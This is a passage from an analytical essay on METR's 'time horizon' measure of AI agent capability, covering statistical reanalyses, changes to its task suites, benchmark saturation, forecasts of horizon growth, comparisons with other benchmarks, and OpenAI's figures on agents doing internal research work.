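One commenter replied that a measure that fails to explain differences between people can still work for AI, because AI's abilities may have different bottlenecks. Another compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the regular relationships between the scale of a model's training and its prediction error. Scaling laws are useful, the commenter argued, even though nobody can derive them from first principles. The author thought the evidence for scaling laws was stronger, but had already conceded that a strange measure can be useful if it correlates with what people care about.

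Daniel Filan (2026), the host of AXRP, pointed out to Rein that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and that solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, although far fewer people do. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out, because other benchmarks already test models on questions that few people can answer. So METR deliberately treats the two problems as equal. But not all of its tasks fit this intention. One requires finding two inputs that produce the same output (a collision) in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Rein said that this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

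### How well time predicts success

METR's main reply is that human time predicts models' success well on its own tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares each task's human time, on a logarithmic scale, with the average success rate of all the models. The R², the share of the variation in success that human time accounts for, is about 0.8. Models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models, which suggests that a single scale of difficulty captures much of what determines their success.

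An R² of 0.8 is high, but the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Height predicts arithmetic scores well across a whole school but poorly within one class. Human time could likewise separate tasks that take seconds from tasks that take hours, but be little help in comparing a 5-minute task with a 15-minute one. METR writes that tasks with the same human time "vary widely in difficulty for models". In its experiment with the renamed files, human time more than doubled, yet o1 did better.

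SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, is also an exception within software. The prices should roughly reflect how many hours the jobs take, but Kwa reports in his January note for METR that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and that he still doesn't know why.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each task's difficulty purely from which models passed it, using results from METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks. They then compared difficulty with human time. On METR's tasks, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time was close to linear (R² = 0.81), and human time increased 2.26-fold with each extra unit of difficulty.

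They then used this line to predict human times on Cybench, a set of security contests. About 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. This is good evidence that the link extends beyond METR's suite, though only to similar work. The R² on Cybench was lower, at 0.45, and the test excluded tasks that no model had solved. Liu and colleagues also estimated that horizons double about every six months. They did not need human timings on the other benchmarks for this estimate, but they used METR's timings to convert difficulty into minutes.

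Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a reason for the link. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(human time / 50% horizon)

Under Ord's formula, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour ones, because longer tasks have more steps at which it can fail. Ord finds that the formula fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number per model instead of two.

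But the formula predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while METR found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord notes that mixing tasks with different failure rates per minute would make the overall curve shallower. If that is the cause, the gap is a sign that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Ord also points out that models fail at some problems that are quick for people, such as simple spatial reasoning, but can do rote mathematics that would take a person an extremely long time.

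### Replacing the straight line

Nguyen and Fithian made the most thorough attempt to measure the relationship between human time and difficulty. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in TH1.1. METR assumes that every doubling of human time lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the amount:

log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂(human time))

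Here a is different for each model, while all the models share b and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty. The function can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it can't fall, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's formula with one slope for all the models. METR had earlier tried flexible curves, but they didn't improve its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian say this was probably because METR fitted a separate curve for each model. With one shared curve, the results from all 26 models help determine its shape.

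Their fuller version is an item-response model, which estimates each task's difficulty partly from the AI models' successes and failures. Human time provides only a starting estimate, so a task, or a whole family of similar tasks, can be harder or easier than others of the same length. The fitting procedure alternates between using the current curve to improve the difficulty estimates and using those estimates to improve the curve.

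It also accounts for repeated runs not being independent. If they were, METR's usual analysis would predict that a model passes every run or fails every run on about 60% of tasks. The real figure is 83%, so eight runs of one model on one task provide much less information than eight separate tests.

A more flexible curve always fits the data it was built on at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their methods on data they had held back. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had held back each group once. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the measures test the 50% and 80% horizons directly by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer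 ones.

Both the simple and the fuller version beat the straight line on all 12 scores. The straight line, which had one slope for all models, itself beat METR's original method on 11 of the 12. Most of the improvement over the straight line came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, all three methods gave nearly the same curves. The reanalysis therefore matters more for interpreting the middle of METR's graph than for the latest horizons.

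### Two tenfold jumps

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for a model than a typical two-minute one. The overhead that METR saw in its recordings of short tasks may explain this. If people's times in this range depend largely on how long it takes to read the instructions, those times would be a poor guide to difficulty.

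On METR's graph, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. To see how different they can be, take an invented curve that rises by 0.2 for each doubling of human time in the flat stretch and by 1 for each doubling above it, with b = 0.6:

| Change in 50% horizon | Rise in difficulty | Required rise in log-odds | Success on tasks at the old horizon |
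| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 50% to 60% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 2.0 | 50% to 88% |

With a straight line, both rows would end at 88%. With the bent curve, a model needs only a small improvement to cross the flat stretch, and further improvement then lengthens its horizon much more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian find that a real model with a 15-minute horizon is only a little better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length. The horizons they estimate for some models in this range fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

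A straight line can have an R² of 0.8 overall and still fit poorly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, because that range covers about four of the roughly 17 doublings in task length between one second and 30 hours.

### Ability without minutes

The analysis gives each model a horizon and an ability score, the a in the formula, which depends on the model's results on every task. The ability scores have no natural unit. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted them to match METR's scale, the scores reproduced METR's original points almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons did.

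METR's straight line seems to have given a good estimate of overall ability, even where its conversion into minutes is doubtful, because the flat stretch is short and has little effect on an estimate based on the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they argue that if the relationship is bent, METR's points are better described as ability scores than as time horizons.

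But the match can't show that ability grows exponentially. Test scores rank models but don't by themselves measure how far apart their abilities are. If three models score 40%, 50% and 60%, the second improvement may be much larger than the first, because the remaining questions may be harder. Item-response methods estimate these distances by assuming that the chance of success rises with ability along a particular S-shaped curve. A different curve would keep the models in nearly the same order but could change the gaps between them.

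Two hours is twice as long as one, but a model that can do tasks that take humans twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable. The 50% horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that release would have added more than all earlier AI progress combined. If it were instead proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, progress would have been roughly steady since 2019. METR's data can't show which relationship is correct.

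This objection defeats the claim that "AI capability" is growing exponentially, but not the narrower claim about the length, in human time, of the tasks models can complete. Someone who wants to know when models will manage month-long software tasks needs a forecast in human time, not a measure of how much more intelligent those models would be.

### Easy failures and hard tasks

The shape of the success curve also affects the latest horizons. In METR's March 2026 note, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses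 50% later, and there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain its far end.

Barry tried about a dozen other curves and smoothing methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families he had left out, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. Ord's half-life formula also has one shape for all models. After Barry corrected for noise in the human times, four of the methods gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so 12 hours is probably too high.

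Barry's comparison left out methods that estimate a task's difficulty separately from how long it takes humans, although he called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. Jonas Moss used such a method in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and found that a sizable share of tasks were as hard for models as typical tasks that take humans about 22 times as long.

This spread matters most for the 80% horizon. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If half the tasks of that length are 3 log-odds units harder than average and half are 3 units easier, its chances are 17% and 99%, which average only 58%. If it starts from a 50% chance instead, the same spread gives 5% and 95%, which still average 50%.

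Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only 48 seconds on randomly chosen tasks. METR's figure was about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Kwa and Barry disagreed in the comments, arguing that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss accepted that METR's figure does not describe tasks of average difficulty, but was unsure what it does describe.

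Barry's own statistical model, which also allowed for variation in difficulty, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Because the analysts' estimates differ so much, the 80% horizons deserve much less trust than the 50% ones. Estimates of the growth rate differed less, and Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months for the TH1.1 models was close to METR's.

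### Where Witkin's objections fall

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging the construct validity of a measure like the time horizon. They cite Witkin's essay among earlier critiques, and his objections in Transformer fit their list as follows:

| Question | Witkin's objections | Nguyen and Fithian's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the tasks representative, so that solving them shows the intended ability? | Unrealistic tasks, contamination | Assumed to be yes |
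| Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability explain the results? | Uneven contamination, indirectly | Assumed to be yes |
| Does human time have a clear and consistent meaning, and did METR measure it well? | Choice of people, hourly pay, errors that grow with length, missing uncertainty | Assumed to be yes |
| Does human time predict difficulty? | None | Yes overall, but weakly from 2 to 30 minutes |
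| Do equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains? | Errors that grow with length, indirectly | Not between 2 and 30 minutes |

Witkin's case rests almost entirely on questions that Nguyen and Fithian set aside in their reanalysis. Their results can't show that METR's timings are reliable or that its tasks are realistic, so Witkin could accept every result without giving up any of his objections. He hardly discusses whether human time predicts difficulty, which was the main concern of Marcus and Davis.

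Contamination is relevant to the second question as well as the first. If a task appeared in only some models' training data, it is easy for those models and hard for the others, so no single difficulty score can describe it.

The fitted curve offers a weak test of Witkin's claim about long tasks. If METR had greatly exaggerated the human times of tasks lasting several hours but not those lasting half an hour, difficulty should rise more slowly at the upper end of the curve, because some of the recorded increase in length would be false. Nguyen and Fithian found the curve close to straight there. This counts against Witkin only if difficulty would rise in a straight line with correct human times, which nobody has established. An error that grew steadily over the whole range would also leave the line straight.

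The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI may change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond 30 hours, the curve relating difficulty to human time could become unusually flat or steep, and that a method which assumes a straight line would not detect the change. If the curve became flat, a small improvement could extend a model's horizon from days to weeks, whereas a steep curve could make horizons appear to stall while models kept improving.

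## What longer task suites found after the essay

Nine days after Transformer ran Witkin's essay, METR replaced the suite he had criticised, and in November 2026 it moved to another. If the exponential trend had been an artifact of the original 170 tasks, it could have disappeared when the tasks changed. The later suites are only a partial test of the graph, because METR also chose the new tasks and set their human times.

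### What TH1.1 changed

METR released TH1.1 on 29 January 2026. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and altered 53 of those it kept, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite are the same as before. The changes to 26 of the altered tasks included a new human time. The added tasks were HCAST tasks that METR had left out of the original paper and that later passed its quality checks.

METR mainly wanted more long tasks, and it increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of the 31 (16%), compared with six of the original 14 (43%). Witkin expects the largest errors at these lengths.

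METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold. To calculate the trend since 2019, it combined their old horizons with the new ones.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old horizons for the earliest models |
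| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. One version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and another from 5.4 to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. These are large changes for the same models, and they support Witkin's modest claim that the individual horizons are unreliable.

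The growth rate was also less stable than METR's error bars suggest. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days for models since 2023. But as METR points out, that interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. Since replacing only part of the suite moved the estimate this far, the difference between a four-month and a five-month doubling time may not mean much.

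METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. To compare them, it ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in one and 270 in the other. METR concluded that the tasks accounted for most of the changes and the software for a fairly small part.

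### How a suite runs out

A benchmark saturates when models do so well on it that their scores no longer show which model is better. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can hardly go any higher.

METR's graph has no maximum score. When a model passes most of the long tasks, its horizon keeps rising, but the estimate becomes much less certain. METR estimates the horizon by finding the task length at which a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, and a very strong model fails too rarely for METR to tell where that is.

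Take an invented model whose success curve has b = 0.6, the shallow slope used earlier, and give it ten tasks of 20 hours each:

| 50% horizon | Chance of success on each task | Expected successes out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 39% | 3.9 |
| 24 hours | 54% | 5.4 |
| 48 hours | 68% | 6.8 |
| 96 hours | 80% | 8.0 |
| 192 hours | 88% | 8.8 |

Luck typically changes the score by one or two tasks, so ten tasks can barely distinguish a 12-hour model from a 24-hour one. The last doubling in the table raises the expected score by less than one task, so a single task with a faulty scoring program or a badly wrong human time can affect the result more than a real doubling in ability.

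The intervals for two successive Anthropic models show how quickly METR reached this point:

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.0 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

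The added long tasks nearly halved the upper limit of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. But three weeks after releasing TH1.1, METR posted its first result for Claude Opus 4.6, and the uncertainty was greater than before the change. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that with one task more or fewer, the estimate of about 14.5 hours might have been eight hours or 20. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

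The apparent jump to Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore be partly noise. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the jump hardly appears in the 80% horizons, where the model lies close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Another took this as evidence that noise had raised the 50% figure, and a third said that some of METR's staff agreed. The 80% horizon is well within the range of the suite, so METR can estimate it without extrapolating beyond its longest tasks, although it isn't independent of the 50% horizon.

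In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In August, the page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says that it has limited capacity and that nobody should treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. The graph was therefore a poor guide for comparing the newest models for much of 2026.

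### Why not just add long tasks?

In April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called METR's confidence intervals "egregious" and blamed them on a shortage of long tasks. The post described METR's work as valuable but criticised METR for cutting off the top of the graph, which hid the upper end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval. It called for tasks lasting 16 hours to five days and questioned why an organisation with enough money hadn't already made them.

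By then, most of TH1.1 was of little use for measuring a leading model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks under four minutes long and 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. In a logistic model, the information from each run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a run with a 98% chance of success provides about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% chance.

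The post's claim that the shortest tasks add roughly nothing is true of what METR can learn about the model's limit. But Barry found that a few failures on those tasks can still distort the estimate.

Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, replied that he wouldn't call the intervals egregious. They mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together. On TH1.1, the interval for GPT-5 is 2 to 8 hours and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.8 to 12 hours. These overlap for most of their length, but a set of tasks that makes one model look better than it is would usually do the same for the other, so METR can be fairly sure which model is stronger without knowing either horizon well. Chan thought METR should find a better way to present this.

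He fully accepted the complaint about long tasks, writing that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was beyond what METR could accurately measure with TH1.1.

Chan also wrote that money wasn't the only obstacle, and gave the example of MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR built with the research group Epoch AI. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. By Chan's account, MirrorCode turned out to be less representative than METR's existing tasks, and models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development.

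The other difficulty is timing people. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three successful attempts would cost at least $24,000, and METR would also have to pay for failed ones. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on a test, since many would have to leave their jobs. A commenter on the April post, answering a question meant for METR's staff, wrote that the incomplete timings for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years. The commenter expected the effort to grow exponentially with task length while the results became less valid, because most jobs that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. The commenter thought that maintaining the original form of the time horizon would eventually stop being worthwhile.

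The post's remaining complaint was wrong, as its authors acknowledged. They thought METR had underrated the models by not testing them in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR had tried both and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. One commenter was surprised, since other groups see large differences between scaffolds.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

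On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, predicted that the leading 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra went a little higher in case the faster recent growth was real. Cotra put a 20% chance on a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above about 40.

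By 5 March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra had joined METR by then but, like Becker, did not take the 12 hours literally. The results on individual tasks were stronger evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure a time horizon that long.

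Cotra also doubted whether time horizons would keep their meaning at that length. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people is nearly impossible, because each step depends on the one before. A month's work is easier to divide, and most projects that take many months are more like collections of jobs lasting a few weeks each. If that were completely true, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could take two months.

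This is awkward for METR, because it doesn't count a task as long if people can easily split it into independent parts. That rule leaves plenty of one-hour tasks but probably few month-long ones, and those few may be unusual. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That would be closer to how companies handle big projects, but the results wouldn't be directly comparable with METR's earlier data points.

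### The November update

METR published the update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026. For TH2, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Citing The Information, Faisal also writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

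This result is more informative than another line fitted to old data because it can be compared with predictions made beforehand. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1 in November 2025. A doubling every seven months would have brought the leading model to about 17 hours a year later, and a doubling every four months to about 43. A 40-hour working week is close to the four-month projection, well above Cotra's January forecast, and far below Cotra's March guess of 100 hours. In April, Lee had expected week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months.

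The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued after METR changed the tasks, which counts against the idea that a few lucky successes in the old suite had produced it. Whether the horizons are really 40 hours depends on the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A growth rate measured across TH1.1 and TH2 also depends on whether METR set the human times consistently in both. If TH2's times are too long compared with TH1.1's, the rise between the two suites is overstated.

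Suppose horizons seem to double every 3.6 months for 18 months, which makes five doublings, and the models at the end of that period have horizons from TH2:

| Error in TH2's human times relative to TH1.1's | Real doublings in 18 months | Real doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as long as they should be | 6 | 3 months |
| None | 5 | 3.6 months |
| Twice as long | 4 | 4.5 months |
| Four times as long | 3 | 6 months |

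TH2's times would have to be more than five times too long relative to TH1.1's to bring the rate back to one doubling every seven months. An error that large seems unlikely for a whole suite but possible for single tasks, since about a fifth of METR researchers' estimates for the older tasks were wrong by more than a factor of four. A consistent error of a factor of two would be much easier to believe. Growth would then still be fast, but the apparent speed-up since 2025 would become a slight slowdown.

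### Work that no program can grade

METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, especially the kind that would matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The summary at the head of Faisal's article, that no model cleared the bar, is therefore too strong. Claude Opus 5.5 could have reached the bar without designing an evaluation that METR would use,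 if the bar is lower than METR's standard for adopting one.

The improvement over one year is real progress on a task that developers can't easily train for, but it doesn't show how fast such abilities are growing. A move from clearly below a bar to slightly above it could be a large step or a small one, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

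METR now relies less on time horizons to assess new models. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. A NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it, so outsiders can check even less of this assessment than of the graph, for which METR publishes its data and code.

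### Which objections survive

The judgment tasks are METR's best answer to Witkin's complaint about realism. Designing an evaluation is work that METR's own staff do, and people score it as they would a colleague's proposal. The results also support his suspicion that success on clean tasks is weak evidence of success at work of this kind. But a judgment of whether work meets a standard can't be converted into hours, so METR can't plot it on the graph. The horizons therefore still mostly reflect tasks with checkable answers.

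TH1.1 did little to reduce contamination, since all its new tasks came from HCAST. Newly written tasks are less likely to be contaminated while METR keeps them private, though companies can still train on similar work.

Witkin's criticism of the human timings has become harder to answer. His complaints that METR recruited the wrong people and rewarded them for working slowly apply to less of the newer suites, because METR never timed people on some of the tasks. But for those tasks METR relies on judgments that outsiders can't easily check, instead of flawed measurements. Witkin's main worry was that the error grows with task length, and METR has extended the graph to the lengths for which it has the least data on people.

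Evidence from outside METR is more useful for checking the growth rate than the horizons themselves. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the measures it examined, which mainly test programming and mathematics. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is hard to verify. Its findings make it less likely that METR's timings created the acceleration, but they can't show whether a task that METR calls a week's work would really take someone a week.

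Timing people on a sample of the new tasks would answer that question. Having three people attempt each of ten tasks of about 40 hours would cost around $60,000 at METR's lowest rate, before bonuses and failed attempts. If an outside group chose and supervised the workers, this would also be the first direct check on METR's longest tasks by anyone other than METR.

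## How the graph compares with other fields and with work inside companies

METR's suites cover little besides software and AI research, so they can't show whether models are improving as fast in other fields. In July 2025, six months before Witkin's essay, METR looked for the same trend in nine existing benchmarks, including tests of contest mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving. AI companies have since released figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own researchers, which is a harder test of what the graph means.

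### Nine borrowed benchmarks

METR took the models' scores from public sources and worked out how long the questions would take a person. Many published scores are a single percentage for a whole benchmark, which isn't enough to fit both the height and the slope of a success curve. In those cases METR used the slope from its own tasks (b = 0.6) and found the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's score. When METR tried this method on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two.

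The human times came from a variety of places:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Source of the human times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Two experts' times for each question |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Thomas Kwa's own times on 28 problems, of which he solved 24 |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Kwa's estimate of how a contestant should divide up the exam |
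| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Kwa's typical times on similar problems when he was preparing for job interviews |
| OSWorld | Using a computer by sight | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |

In mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer and web use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be one reason, since OSWorld's creators found them in more than 75% of the failures they examined. Self-driving horizons doubled far more slowly, about every 20 months.

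The differences in level confirm that no model has a single time horizon. The Epoch AI essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that OSWorld's tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, while AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Do these benchmarks share METR's errors?

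Witkin said in a comment on Transformer that he wished he'd had space to discuss this study. He denied that it measured lots of different things in lots of different ways. He wrote that many of the human times were guesses, that the tasks had similar problems with realism, and that the leading companies were "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". He thought that with so many correlated errors, the agreement between benchmarks couldn't support METR's result.

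Witkin is right about the guesses, and Mock AIME shows how much can depend on them. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range of about 5 to 24 minutes. He then adjusted for the chance that a strong contestant gets each question right, which he put at 98% for the first and 10% for the last. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, this adjustment raises the longest question from 24 minutes to four hours. More than half of the range in task length, measured in doublings, comes from a guess about how many people would fail. METR made no such adjustment to its own tasks.

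But guesses produce agreement only if they are wrong in the same direction. Kwa's memory of his interview practice isn't obviously connected to how METR paid its contractors, and none of those contractors timed the mathematics problems. Slow baseliners and leaked HCAST solutions can't explain why mathematics scores rose so quickly. The agreement is also loose. Doubling every two months means 64-fold growth in a year, while doubling every six months means fourfold growth, so the study can't confirm METR's four-month figure precisely.

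Witkin doesn't mention the borrowed slope, an error the benchmarks could share with METR's graph. If the success rate on tasks of one length rises from 50% to 80%, the horizon grows by 2.3 doublings with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, but by only about 1.2 doublings with a slope of 1.2. METR found that the real slope on LiveCodeBench was much steeper than 0.6 and that using the borrowed slope exaggerated the growth there. METR could estimate the slope and avoid the problem where it had separate results for easy, medium and hard problems.

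Witkin's best point is about training, because it affects every benchmark in the same direction. Companies can train their models on contest mathematics and programming as easily as on METR's kind of task, since a program can check the answers to all of them. METR agrees that benchmarks are easier to improve on than real work, and adds that people may tend to create benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. METR found the slowest growth in self-driving, the only field in the study measured by real use. That fits Witkin's suspicion, but the data covers only Tesla's product, comes from driver surveys and tracking apps, and concerns a field where physical hardware and safety matter a great deal. METR thinks Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

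The study therefore makes it unlikely that flaws specific to METR's suite caused the fast growth. It can't show that growth is as fast on work that companies find hard to turn into training problems.

### Fields where time predicts little

The method also failed on some benchmarks. On Video-MME, which tests understanding of videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR rejected such estimates and left out any benchmark where, for most models, doubling the task length lowered the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. Video length is also a poor substitute for the time a person would need, since a person can skip through a long video to find the relevant part.

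Mertens and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for ordinary work, having found that human time was a weak predictor of success across economically relevant tasks. When the link is weak, a small change in success rate produces a large change in the time horizon. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 60% success on tasks of a given length. Its horizon becomes 1.6 times as long with METR's slope of 0.6, but 16 times as long with a slope of 0.1. Where the link is weak, a plain success rate is therefore more informative, since a graph of time horizons could show explosive growth when models had become only slightly more reliable.

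### How OpenAI counts success

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing a company's own research work. It estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate between August and mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

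OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company had measured success up to then. It differs from METR's method in almost every respect:

| | METR's graph | OpenAI's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of tasks | METR chooses them in advance | Researchers choose what to give the agents |
| Setting | Mostly self-contained | The company's own code and equipment |
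| Human time | Measured, or estimated by METR | Estimated |
| Judge of success | Usually a scoring program | An AI agent that classifies the outcome |
| Unclear outcomes | Rare, because of the scoring programs | Left out |
| Human help | None | Common |

OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

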